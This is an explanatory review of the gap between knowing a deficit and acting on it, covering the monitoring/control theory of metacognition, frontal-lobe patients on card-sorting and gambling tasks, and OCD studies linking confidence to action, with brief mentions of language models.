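# Dissociations between knowing a deficit and acting on it in humans and language models

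## Monitoring, control and what counts as a dissociation

Metacognition is a system's assessment and regulation of its own thinking, memory or performance. A student revising for an exam assesses herself when she notices that she hasn't learned a chapter, and regulates herself when she rereads it. In everyday life, regulation usually follows assessment, but after a brain injury or in some psychiatric illnesses, people can lose one and keep the other. Researchers have recently asked similar questions about language models, the programs behind chatbots, although Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, find no agreed definition of metacognition in that research.

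Two hypothetical patients illustrate the dissociation between knowing a deficit and acting on it. Both take a tablet every evening and have begun to forget it. The first, a woman recovering from a head injury, describes the problem accurately. She can name the doses she missed last week and expects to miss more. But she has not opened her pill organiser or set an alarm, and on Thursday she forgets again. The second, a man of eighty, insists that his memory is fine and takes offence when his doctor asks about it. Yet he fills a pill organiser every Sunday and has asked his daughter to ring him at eight each night.

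*Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a pill organiser to illustrate the normal case, in which an older person recognises their lapses and so starts using the aid. An action that reduces the harm from a deficit in this way is called a compensation. The woman knows about her deficit but does not compensate for it, whereas the man compensates for his but, judging by what he says, does not know about it. Describing what has gone wrong in each case requires terms for how knowing and doing affect each other, and the standard ones date from 1990.

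### Two levels and two flows

The psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, built their account on three principles. The first is that cognitive processes split into at least two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as reading, memorising or retrieving an answer, and the meta-level oversees it. They adapted these terms from Hilbert's "metamathematics" and Carnap's "metalanguage". The second principle is that the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object level, something like a running simulation. This draws on Conant and Ashby's (1970) argument that a system cannot steer a changing process towards a goal without a model of it.

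The third principle is that information flows between the levels in two directions. In monitoring, it flows from the object level to the meta-level and updates the model there, as when someone gives an answer and senses that it is wrong. In control, it flows from the meta-level to the object level and changes what the object level does by starting, continuing or stopping an action. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it.

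A person speaking into a telephone handset learns nothing about the other end by speaking. Control likewise yields no information, so Nelson and Narens argued that a system also needs a monitoring component that is "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of control. The definitions allow one to occur without the other, but whether this happens in a given mind or machine is an empirical question. The 1990 chapter describes a system without monitoring as acting with no feedback, and one without control as a "spylike" mechanism that has information but no influence. The woman with the unopened pill organiser is close to the second case.

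The boundary between the levels is less clear than the diagram suggests. In *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, Koriat and Helstrup point out that the same type of process may help perform a task at one time and supervise a task at another, and that it is often hard to tell which level a process belongs to. They keep the distinction because it is useful, which seems the right approach.

### What people judge and what they decide

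Nelson and Narens illustrated the scheme with a college student preparing for an exam. Before she starts, she makes ease-of-learning judgements about which items will be hard, which help her choose a method and plan her time. She also sets a "norm of study", the degree of mastery she thinks the exam will demand plus a margin for forgetting. While she studies, she makes a judgement of learning for each item she can currently recall, estimating whether she will still recall it in the exam. She keeps studying the item until that judgement reaches the norm, then moves on.

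She makes different judgements in the exam. When she cannot recall a name, she may still have a feeling of knowing, a sense that the answer is in memory and that she would recognise it. Whether she begins to search at all depends on a very quick feeling of this kind. She stops searching when the feeling falls below a threshold, or when the reward no longer seems worth more time. If an answer comes to mind, she writes it down only if her confidence that it is right exceeds a further threshold. This last decision, to volunteer an answer or withhold it, later became the basis of an experimental procedure known as free report.

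Confidence judgements concern an answer already produced, while the other three judgements are predictions. For research, the difference in how psychologists measure monitoring and control matters more. They usually measure monitoring by asking the person and control by recording what the person does, such as how many seconds she spends on an item. Nelson and Narens treated self-reports with caution, comparing introspection to a telescope studied by someone who wants to know both what it gets right and how it distorts. A rating can mislead even when the monitoring behind it is sound. Someone who thinks of two plausible answers but is allowed to give only one may report low confidence in it while feeling quite sure that one of the two is correct.

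People's judgements also guide their decisions less closely than the student's story implies. In one experiment, Nelson and Leonesio let people study each item for as long as they liked and told them to continue until they were sure of perfect recall. They later recalled 49% of the items. That figure alone cannot show whether they misjudged their learning or judged it correctly and stopped studying anyway.

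In his chapter for Keren and Wu's *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* (2015), Asher Koriat notes that researchers generally assume that monitoring informs control, but that control must also take account of a person's goals and beliefs about memory. Learners who want to master everything spend longest on the items they judge hard. Koriat and Helstrup report that when learners have little time, or a target of only a few items, they turn to the easy ones. The same judgement of difficulty can lead to opposite behaviour, so an observer who does not know the goal cannot infer the judgement from the behaviour.

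People's threshold for giving an answer can also shift while their memory stays the same. Nelson and Narens cite findings that marijuana makes people give more wrong answers in recall tests, while high altitude, in a study at Mount Everest, made them give fewer. The chance of recalling the right answer did not change in either case.

### Four combinations, and why two of them look alike

If monitoring and control can each work or fail, there are four combinations. A quiz that lets players pass on a question shows how they differ.

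| | Control works | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring works** | Confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The player passes mostly where the answer would have been wrong, and passes more often when errors cost more. | Confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but the player gives doubtful answers as readily as sure ones, whatever errors cost. |
| **Monitoring fails** | The player acts on confidence and grows more cautious when errors cost more, but passes on right answers about as often as wrong ones. | Confidence does not track correctness, and actions do not follow confidence. |

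Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and a pass scores nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average, so a good player answers only when *p* exceeds two thirds. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, the threshold is *c*/(1 + *c*), which rises as the penalty grows.

Suppose Ruth and Tom each face ten questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Both answer all ten, get six right and four wrong, and finish on minus two. Their performances look identical, but their confidence differs. If asked, Ruth would have put 90% on each of her six right answers and 20% on each of her four wrong ones. She had the information she needed to pass on those four and score six, so her monitoring is excellent but her control is missing. Tom would have put 70% on every answer.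 Answering everything was sound control given his beliefs, because answering is worthwhile whenever confidence is above two thirds. His problem is poor monitoring, since he can't tell which of his answers are likely to be wrong.

So a flat pattern of behaviour, the same action on every item, fits good monitoring without control and good control without monitoring equally well. (A player with Tom's ratings and Ruth's indifference to ratings would produce it too, which hardly helps the spectator.)

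Two further measurements distinguish Tom from Ruth. Asking for confidence after each answer reveals the difference in monitoring, and changing the stakes tests whether the threshold for answering moves. If the penalty rises to four points, the threshold should rise to 80%. Tom now passes on all ten questions and scores zero, while Ruth keeps answering and finishes on minus ten. Coupling, a related but distinct property, is how closely actions follow confidence from item to item while the stakes stay fixed. Ruth has no coupling, and Tom's cannot be measured because his confidence never varies.

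### Calibration and discrimination

So far, "good monitoring" has covered two properties, and a person can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely a person's overall confidence matches their overall success rate. Discrimination is how much more confident they are in their right answers than in their wrong ones. *Differences in metacognitive functioning between obsessive–compulsive disorder patients and highly compulsive individuals* uses the simplest formulas. Calibration is average confidence minus the percentage correct, and discrimination is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong answers. Two more players, Ines and Omar, also get six of ten right.

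| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | Average confidence | Calibration (0 is perfect) | Discrimination | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 20% | 62% | +2 | 70 | 1 |
| Tom | 70% | 70% | 70% | +10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ines | 100% | 80% | 92% | +32 | 20 | 1 |
| Omar | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Ines scores 1 because every right answer outranks every wrong one, even though her ratings are far too high. Nelson and Narens preferred gamma, a related statistic that also depends only on the order of the ratings. They liked it partly because its expected value stays the same when a person becomes more or less willing to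 express confidence.

Omar is perfectly calibrated on average but could not pick out any of his wrong answers, while Ines could pick out all four of hers. Ines still answers everything in the original quiz, because even her doubtful answers sit at 80%, above the two-thirds threshold. She therefore produces the flat pattern despite perfect discrimination and faithful control. Her threshold passes 80% only when the penalty exceeds four points, and she then drops exactly the four wrong answers. Testing her only at the original penalty would have missed both abilities.

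Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Ruth is only two points out overall, but her answers at 90% were always right and those at 20% always wrong. A calibration curve, which plots the proportion correct at each level of confidence, would show that she was underconfident at 90% and overconfident at 20%.

All these measures depend to some degree on task difficulty. Pournaghdali and colleagues note that when a person performs near chance, there is little for confidence to track, so the person may appear to have poor metacognition when the real loss is in memory. One remedy is the M-ratio, which divides a measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by a measure of task performance in the same units. Pournaghdali and colleagues report evidence that calibration may still influence this ratio.

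### Knowing about a deficit and noticing an error

Omar knows that he gets four questions in ten wrong, but not which four. His case simply illustrates a distinction that clinicians make on other grounds, between knowing in general that one has a deficit and knowing that a particular answer is wrong as one gives it.

*Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* (Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between stable knowledge of one's own abilities and the tracking of current processing to the psychologist John Flavell. In rehabilitation, the influential version comes from *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation* (Crosson, Barco and colleagues, 1989). It describes three kinds of awareness: intellectual awareness is knowing that one has a deficit, emergent awareness is recognizing a problem as it happens, and anticipatory awareness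 is expecting a problem before it arises. These form a pyramid, in which a person must know of the deficit before they can notice errors as they occur. Toglia and Kirk later dropped that requirement. In their model, a person may notice errors as they occur without having an accurate general view of the impairment, or may have an accurate view and still miss the errors.

There are reasons to expect both patterns. As Sigala and colleagues explain, stored knowledge of a deficit should depend mainly on memory, while catching an error depends on executive functions such as working memory and monitoring one's own responses. Damage to these executive functions could leave the stored knowledge intact. Conversely, a patient might notice a mistake when it happens but then forget it, so that their general self-image never changes.

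Healthy people show a mild form of the same gap. Koriat and three colleagues had volunteers study word pairs and predict whether they would recall each one. The predictions were much the same whether the volunteers expected a test immediately, in a week or in a year. Koriat and Helstrup report that when a separate group estimated how many words learners would recall after different delays, the estimates closely followed actual forgetting. People know that memories fade but do not apply that knowledge when they judge individual items.

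The kind of knowledge a person has about a deficit limits how they can compensate for it. Crosson and colleagues sorted compensations by what triggers them. An anticipatory compensation starts when the person foresees trouble, and a recognition compensation starts when the person notices trouble under way. A situational compensation is used every time a certain type of occasion arises, and an external one depends on another person or a change to the surroundings. The old man's Sunday routine is situational and his daughter's call is external. Neither requires him to notice, on any particular evening, that he is about to forget. Withholding a doubtful answer in a quiz, however, requires a signal about that particular answer, and general modesty can't provide it.

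### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is impaired while another is spared. Bell and Halligan, in *Cognitive Neurology*, describe the traditional method for studying dissociations that involve awareness, which is to compare what patients report with how they perform. A patient may score just below the cutoff for normal performance on one task and just above it on another, even though the two scores barely differ. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, therefore also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's scores on the two tasks.

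Neuropsychologists traditionally took a single dissociation as suggestive evidence that the two abilities rely on different parts of the mind, but one task may simply be harder. If all the patients in a clinic, like the woman with the unopened pill organiser, described their lapses well but did little about them, reporting and compensating might draw on separate systems. Both might instead draw on one system, with compensating demanding more of it, so that mild damage impairs compensating first.

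A double dissociation adds a patient with the opposite pattern, which makes the explanation based on task difficulty look much weaker. If compensating is the harder task, this patient should not manage it while failing at the easier one. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, also required that the two patients have damage in different places, and took the result to show that each function had its own location in the brain. He called double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof" (Davies, 2010, *Double Dissociation*). Later cognitive neuropsychologists dropped the location requirement and used double dissociations as evidence for separate components of the mind.

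Davies, following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, explains that ruling out a single-system explanation takes a crossover between patients, in which one reports better than the other but compensates worse. If a mildly injured patient scores 90 for reporting and 60 for compensating, and a severely injured one scores 20 and 40, each does better on a different task, which looks like a double dissociation. But the first patient beats the second on both tasks, and two degrees of damage to a single system could produce all four scores if reporting survives mild damage well and then collapses. Even with a crossover, the conclusion that there are two systems is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, and Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic double dissociations too.

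It also matters which two abilities are dissociated. The woman seems to have monitoring without control. The old man does not show the reverse, because without any monitoring he could not fit his actions to his lapses. If his routine really is a response to his forgetting, then information about the forgetting reaches his behaviour but not what he says, and the dissociation is between two ways of expressing the same knowledge. The routine may have other explanations. He may have filled a pill organiser for twenty years out of habit, his daughter may have arranged everything, or he may know very well that he forgets and be too proud to say so. A precaution that he devised himself after the forgetting began, and that he takes only for the things he forgets, would be evidence against the first two explanations, but pride is harder to rule out.

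## Frontal-lobe patients who state the rule and break it

Researchers have described real patients like the hypothetical woman with the unopened pill organiser. Many of them have damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Some of these patients can state the rule of a task, predict that their next move will break it, and then make that move. Much of the evidence comes from a card game.

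### The card-sorting task

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, four cards lie in front of the participant, showing one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The participant places each card from a deck of 128 with one of these four. A card with two red crosses could go with the triangle by colour, the stars by number or the yellow crosses by shape. The experimenter says whether each placement is right or wrong, but not which rule applies. After ten right placements in a row, the rule changes without warning, and the participant has to drop the old rule and find the new one. The test ends when the participant has completed six such runs, called categories, or has used all the cards.

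The psychologist Brenda Milner gave the test to patients at the Montreal Neurological Institute before and after surgeons removed part of the brain, often to treat epilepsy. The patients' results, which she published in 1963 and 1964, depended on which part the surgeons removed. Kolb (2022) gives the averages in *Brenda Milner*.

| Area removed | Categories before surgery | Categories after | Errors before | Errors after |
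|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and outer frontal lobe (dorsolateral) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Underside of the frontal lobe (orbitofrontal) and temporal lobe | 5.3 | 4.9 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Back of the brain | 4.5 | 4.6 | 39.8 | 31.0 |

After surgery, patients in the first group often kept sorting by a rule that had stopped working, an error known as perseveration. The experimenter said "wrong" each time, so the patients did not have to detect the mistake themselves. Milner saw something similar with a maze of 100 nail heads, where a counter clicked loudly whenever the patient strayed from the hidden path. Patients were told to go back one step after each click and never to move diagonally. Kolb reports that frontal patients broke these rules far more often than other patients or healthy people.

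Removing frontal tissue does not always have this effect. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, describe K.M., a 27-year-old man who did well at category sorting after surgeons removed about a third of his frontal-lobe mass. An injury at 16 had damaged that tissue, which was causing seizures, so removing it may have freed the rest of his brain from interference.

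A low score alone does not show that a patient knew the rule. In *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, Teuber (1972) lists three ways in which frontal patients fail the test. Some have trouble discovering the rules, many stick to an old rule, and some inexplicably abandon a rule that is still correct. But he also describes patients who glanced at the cards and announced at once that the test could be done by "color, form and number". One correctly guessed that the experimenter was starting with colour. He then said that his next card would be wrong, put it down, and carried on in the same way, calling out "wrong! and wrong again!"

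Researchers often call this pattern a dissociation between knowing and doing. Teuber called it "a curious mismatch between intention and action". The patient resembles Ruth, the quiz player who gave answers she thought were probably wrong, except that he knew the right move, whereas Ruth's only alternative was to pass. He made his predictions about particular cards before hearing the experimenter's verdict, so they are much better evidence of monitoring than a general admission that he was bad at the test. However, this is an anecdote about one man, with no count of how many patients behaved as he did.

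### Recognising an error and using it

In 1962, the neuropsychologist Alexander Luria and his colleagues studied a more extreme case at a Moscow hospital, a 43-year-old office worker with a large tumour pressing on her frontal lobes (Luria, Pribram and Homskaya, 1964, *An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance Produced by a Left Frontal*). They told her to tap twice whenever the experimenter tapped once. She repeated the instruction correctly, then tapped once. When they asked her to show a fist in response to a raised finger, she said that she would raise her fist, but raised her finger.

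Saying the right answer as she acted did not help her. The experimenters asked her to raise her left hand on "one" and her right hand on "two", and had her practise by answering "left" or "right" without moving. She did this eight times without a mistake. When they brought the movements back, she answered "right" to "two" while raising her left hand. (Some language models likewise give a correct rationale and then choose something else.) She seemed to understand what people wanted, since she could pick out a symbol named in advance from as many as twelve.

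The patient did better when the instruction looked like the action. When asked to lay out one black and two white draughts pieces in a repeating row, she recited the sequence correctly but laid a simpler one. She succeeded only with a written list in front of her that had the word "black" in black and the word "white" in white. Luria and colleagues concluded that she understood and remembered instructions but could not use them to organise her actions.

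Her awareness of her own errors was much less consistent. After tapping once instead of twice, she said that she had done it correctly, even though she could still recite the instruction. On another task, she was supposed to tap when she saw a cross, but she did nothing and then said that she had tapped. At other times she admitted a mistake but could not identify or correct it. Unlike Teuber's card sorter, she often failed to notice that her action did not match the instruction she remembered, so much of her trouble may lie in monitoring.

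The experimenters tested whether she could judge other people's mistakes better than her own. She judged a third person's deliberate errors in the finger-and-fist task somewhat more accurately than her own, but the results were inconclusive, and her condition worsened before anyone could repeat the test. Another frontal patient did show the expected difference. If that difference holds up, the problem cannot be a general inability to compare an action with an instruction.

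By 1970 there were two accounts of such patients. Teuber reported that Luria and his colleagues called the symptom a defect in evaluating errors, whereas Konow and Pribram (1970), in *Error recognition and utilization produced by injury to the frontal cortex*, argued that it was a defect in using them. Konow and Pribram's patients often recognised their mistakes but could not act on that recognition. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the first defect is a failure of monitoring and the second a failure of control, though both produce the same card-sorting errors.

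The Moscow patient is weak evidence about the frontal lobes in particular, because the widespread damage to her brain could just as well have produced her symptoms. Her tumour was seven centimetres long, the whole left half of her brain was swollen, and she died about a day after the operation. Luria and colleagues therefore urged caution, though they also thought widespread damage brings out the effect of a local injury "in relief and caricature", because the rest of the brain can no longer make up for it.

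### Goal neglect

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, use the term goal neglect for "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood". In one of their tasks, pairs of letters and digits flashed up side by side, and participants read aloud only the letters on one side. Late in each trial, a plus sign meant they should read from the right for the remaining pairs, and a minus sign meant the left. Some participants ignored the sign but could still explain afterwards what it had meant.

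Patients with frontal damage often stated an instruction but failed to follow it. Healthy people with low scores on tests of general intelligence often did the same, so the failure evidently does not require a brain injury. Duncan and colleagues argue that general intelligence largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes.

Goal neglect is less puzzling than the behaviour of Teuber's patient, who had the rule in mind as he broke it. Someone who can explain the plus sign after the trial must have remembered the instruction, but may not have been thinking of it when the sign appeared. A person who forgets to post a letter and remembers at bedtime is in much the same position.

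### The Iowa gambling task

The patients in these experiments broke an experimenter's rules, but other frontal patients harm their own interests. Loring and Meador describe E.V.R., a successful 35-year-old accountant who had surgery for a tumour on the underside of his frontal lobes. His basic skills and manners remained appropriate, but he put his savings into a partnership with a former colleague who had been fired, and lost everything. He then lost several jobs and two marriages.

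Researchers at the University of Iowa designed a card game to reproduce this kind of trouble in the laboratory. The player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card in decks A and B pays $100 in play money, but occasional penalties total $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. Cards in decks C and D pay only $50 each, but their penalties total $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Players know none of this at the start.

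In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) gave the game to ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. They stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they thought was going on. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly from arousal.

Seven of the ten healthy players eventually explained which decks were bad in the long run and why. The other three never reached that explanation but still chose well. As a group, the healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat before drawing from the bad ones, before they could explain the difference. Three of the six patients also worked out which decks were good and which were bad but kept choosing badly. None of the patients developed the anticipatory sweating.

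Bechara and colleagues took this as support for the somatic marker hypothesis, which is that bodily signals learned from past rewards and losses steer people away from bad options. On this account, healthy players receive these signals before they consciously know anything about the decks. Patients who never receive the signals might know the facts and still not act on them.

The claim about healthy players depends on how thoroughly the experimenters questioned them. A player who answers a broad question about the game with "I'm not sure yet" may still have a fair idea of which deck pays best. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) therefore asked healthy players to rate each deck and estimate what it would win or lose. When players chose well, their answers nearly always showed enough knowledge to explain the choice. They reported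 the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, so people with no brain damage showed a mild form of the patients' inconsistency.

Replying in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) pointed out that Maia and McClelland had neither tested patients nor measured skin conductance. They added that their hypothesis requires only that emotion assists decisions, not that the bodily signals are unconscious. The first point is fair. Maia and McClelland's results seriously weaken the claim that healthy players choose well before they know why, but they do not affect the evidence from the three patients who knew and still chose badly.

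Three patients is a small sample, though, and neither study asked them more detailed questions. A patient may know that decks A and B are bad without knowing how much they cost, and the $100 that each card pays is tempting. Such knowledge could be accurate but not detailed enough to guide a choice.

The order of the cards also matters, because the bad decks pay more from the first draw and their heavy losses come later. Most players therefore learn to prefer the bad decks at first. A patient who cannot reverse that preference would lose money even with perfect knowledge and normal bodily signals. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the decks so the losses came early. Patients with damage in the same region then chose normally, which suggests that they had trouble reversing what they had first learned.

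### Is control what these patients have lost?

The simplest reading of all these cases is that the patients' knowledge is intact but their control is gone. The best test of this reading is *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior* (Stuss, Levine and colleagues, 2000), which supplied the knowledge. It compared 35 patients with frontal damage, 11 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. Everyone first sorted 128 cards in the usual way. The experimenters then told them the possible rules were colour, number and shape, and gave them 64 more cards. For a final 64, which only the patients sorted, the experimenters also announced each change of rule, without saying what the new rule was.

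Patients with damage to the outer surface of the frontal lobes, or to the upper part of the inner surface, did badly in the first round and again after hearing the three possible rules. Many had already named the rules without help. Stuss and colleagues concluded that the problem was "not the lack of knowledge but the use of knowledge". They contrast this with earlier work on schizophrenia, in which telling patients the rules was enough to improve the scores of 62% of those who had done poorly.

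But a patient could recite the three possible rules and still fail to infer from a run of "wrong" that colour was no longer the rule. That would be an important gap in knowledge. Teuber's patient is valuable because his predictions show that he had identified the rule in force.

Announcing the rule changes made a larger difference. The frontal-lobe patients completed more than twice as many categories as in the second round, although they still lagged behind the other patients on several measures. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone went through the rounds in the same order. Teuber had found the same effect by accident. He used to warn his patients that the rule would shift, and he found only slight impairment, whereas Milner found severe impairment. When he retested his patients without the warning, his results agreed with Milner's.

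An announcement that the rule has changed adds little for anyone who has understood the word "wrong". Its effect suggests either that the patients had not concluded this themselves, which would be a failure of monitoring, or that they had but needed prompting to act on it, which would be a failure of control. Stuss and colleagues did not ask patients before each card whether they thought the rule had changed, so their results fit both explanations.

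Weak working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, could also produce the gap. A patient might recall the rule when asked but lose it while handling the cards. This explains goal neglect well, but it poorly explains why the woman said "right" as she raised her left hand. Stuss and colleagues argue against it for a different reason. Weak working memory should cause both perseveration and losing track of a correct rule, but the two errors did not occur together. Patients with damage to the lower part of the inner surface rarely perseverated. Once they had heard the three possible rules, however, they lost track of a correct rule 2.6 times in 64 cards, compared with 1.7 times in the first 128. Stuss and colleagues suspect that the extra information made the patients think about something they had been doing automatically.

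Failure to inhibit a habit fits the most common error, sorting by the old rule, and the Moscow patient's tendency to copy whatever gesture she saw. It does not explain why some patients abandon a rule that is still correct. It also does not explain why the Moscow patient did nothing when she had to tap at the sight of a cross, since she had no gesture to copy and no earlier response to repeat. Nelson and Narens counted stopping an action as part of control, so where this explanation does work, it describes how control fails and is hardly an alternative to the idea that control fails.

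Patients may also break a rule they can state because sorting cards by a rule is harder than reciting it. Any single dissociation is open to this kind of explanation, and it is hard to dismiss here because some healthy people also neglected goals, and some healthy gamblers described a better strategy than they played. A frontal patient who followed rules well but could not state them would help settle the matter, but none of these studies describes one.

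Even the patients who best fit the simple reading retained some control. Those who kept sorting by a rule that no longer applied could often switch once the experimenter announced a change. In Crosson and colleagues' terms, the announcement is an external compensation, like the telephone call from the old man's daughter. The experimenter did not say which rule to use next, so the patients still had to find and apply it themselves.

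## Confidence and action in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often know that their compulsions are excessive. Psychiatrists call such compulsions ego-dystonic, meaning they conflict with the person's own beliefs and wishes. A man might wash his hands for the tenth time in an hour while agreeing that they were clean after the first. He resembles Teuber's card sorter, who announced his errors before making them, but he has no frontal lobe damage.

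A person can perform a ritual of this kind even when confidence still guides their actions. A woman who is 99% sure that she locked her front door may still have good reason to check it if she thinks a burglary would ruin her. She needs even more confidence to leave without checking, but her actions still depend on how confident she is. To test whether confidence has stopped guiding action, researchers need a task in which every mistake carries the same penalty and participants report their confidence each time they act.

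### The bucket task

Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, gave such a task to 24 adults with OCD and 25 healthy people of similar age and IQ. In each round, a particle flies from the centre of a large circle on a screen to its edge. Before it does, the player slides a bucket around the edge to where they think the particle will land, then rates from 1 to 100 how confident they are that the bucket will catch it. A catch earns ten points and a miss loses ten. Each person played 300 rounds in about 18 minutes.

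The edge has 360 positions, and the bucket covers 36 of them. Particles scatter around a hidden position, with about two thirds landing within 12 positions of it. On each round, the hidden position has a one-in-eight chance of jumping to a random new one. When a particle lands off to one side, the player has to decide whether it is ordinary scatter, which calls for a small adjustment at most, or the sign of a jump, which calls for moving the bucket all the way to where the particle landed.

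The learning rate is the share of the last error that the player corrects:

learning rate = (new bucket position − old bucket position) ÷ (particle position − old bucket position)

Suppose the bucket is centred on 100 and reaches to 118. A particle that lands at 120 just misses it, and the error, measured from the bucket's centre, is 20. A player who then moves the bucket to 110 has a learning rate of 0.5. A player who moves it to 120 has a learning rate of 1 and in effect ignores every particle before the last.

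Vaghi and colleagues compared the players with a mathematical model that plays almost perfectly. The model estimates Ω, the probability that the hidden position has just jumped, and υ, its certainty about where that position is if there was no jump. Its learning rate is Ω + (1 − Ω)(1 − υ). After a long stretch without jumps, υ might be 0.9. If the next particle lands 20 places away, Ω is about 0.04 and the learning rate is about 0.14, so the model moves the bucket about 14% of the way, from 100 to 103. If the particle had landed at 220, Ω would be practically 1 and the model would move the bucket the whole distance.

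The patients' average learning rate was 0.52 and the controls' was 0.31. In the example, an average patient would move the bucket to about 110 and an average control to about 106. Both groups moved further after large errors, but the patients had higher learning rates after small, medium and large errors. Compared with the controls' moves, the patients' moves depended more on the size of the last error and less on how likely it was that the hidden position had jumped. The patients' learning rates were unrelated to their medication dose or to how impulsive they were.

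The patients' confidence looked normal. In both groups, confidence fell after a jump and recovered as new particles arrived, much as the model's certainty did. Vaghi and colleagues then measured coupling, meaning how well the change in a player's confidence between rounds predicted how far the player moved the bucket. The average coefficient was 0.05 for patients and 0.12 for controls. They concluded that patients build an accurate picture of their environment but fail to use it to control their actions.

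Coupling was also weaker in patients with more severe symptoms (*r* = −0.43). But with only 24 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.71 to −0.03, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

### What the patients know

A player's confidence can fall after a jump simply because the last particle landed far away. This requires much less knowledge than locating the hidden position, and nobody asked the players where they thought it was. *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty* describes a similar ambiguity in another game, where players could work out a spaceship's position from what they saw in each round. Only the healthy players' aim became steadier from round to round, and the researchers could not tell whether the patients had missed the wider pattern or had learned it without applying it.

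A further problem is that players rated whether their own bucket would catch the particle, so a good answer depends on where they had put it. While the hidden position stays still, a bucket centred on it catches about 87% of particles, but one that always moves to where the last particle landed catches only about 71%. A player who chases particles should therefore be less confident than one who doesn't. Vaghi and colleagues concede that "patients' confidence reports were not tracking their actions", and they attribute this to the broken link between confidence and action. But judging one's own placement is what Nelson and Narens meant by monitoring, so ratings that follow the environment regardless of what the player has done with the bucket arguably show a failure of monitoring. On this reading, the patients know a good deal about the particles but still judge their own play poorly.

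The analysis could also have hidden a sensible adjustment by the patients, because Vaghi and colleagues rescaled each rating relative to that person's own average and spread. If the patients had rated themselves 15 points lower throughout because they knew they were chasing particles, the rescaling would have removed that difference. The finding of no group difference in confidence therefore means only that confidence rose and fell in a similar pattern in both groups. That pattern was also weak. For a typical player, the task variables explained only 11% (patients) or 15% (controls) of the variation in confidence, compared with more than 80% of the variation in bucket movements.

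A different game better shows how patients judge their own choices. In *The metacognitive paradox of OCD*, Loosen, Zaboski and colleagues (2025) tested 29 patients and 29 controls on a game similar to the Wisconsin card test. Players chose between objects to find out which colour or shape was winning, and the winning feature changed without warning. They rated their confidence after each choice, before learning whether it was right. The patients chose as accurately as the controls and recovered as quickly after each change.

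The patients were less confident than the controls, however. At the hardest level, their average rating was 41 and the controls' was 58, although the patients got 57% right and the controls 53%. If the ratings are read as percentages, the patients were 16 points underconfident and the controls five points overconfident. Yet from one choice to the next, the patients' ratings tracked an ideal observer's certainty more closely than the controls' ratings did. A general failure of monitoring therefore seems unlikely, and if the bucket task did reveal a monitoring failure, it may be specific to that task.

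### Weak coupling with the opposite cause

Seow and Gillan (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, gave an online version of the bucket task and nine psychiatric questionnaires to 437 Americans not selected for any diagnosis. Players with more OCD symptoms had weaker coupling, as expected from the 2017 result, but so did players with higher scores on each of the other eight questionnaires. Six of the nine associations remained significant after correction for multiple testing: those with OCD, alcohol addiction, depression, eating disorders, impulsivity and schizotypy (a set of traits resembling mild schizophrenia).

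People who score high on one such questionnaire tend to score high on others. Seow and Gillan therefore regrouped the 209 questions into three broader dimensions from earlier research: anxious depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts (compulsivity). Only compulsivity was associated with weaker coupling. Coupling was about 18% weaker for each standard deviation of compulsivity, which is roughly the difference between an average scorer and someone who scores higher than five people in six.

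So far this supports the 2017 claim, but highly compulsive people moved the bucket normally and had unusual confidence. Confidence was nearly seven points higher for each standard deviation of compulsivity, and it responded less to jumps, to uncertainty about the hidden position and to whether the player had just caught a particle. The 2017 patients showed the opposite pattern, with abnormal bucket movements and confidence ratings that looked normal. Because a fault in either movement or confidence can weaken the coupling between them, the coefficient alone is not enough to distinguish a failure of control, which the 2017 result seems to be, from a failure of monitoring, which the 2020 result seems to be.

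Seow and Gillan suggest a way to reconcile the two. In their sample, anxious depression went with lower confidence. Many people with OCD are also anxious or depressed, so the two influences might have cancelled out in the 2017 patients. That may be right, but rescaling the 2017 ratings would have hidden any difference in average confidence anyway.

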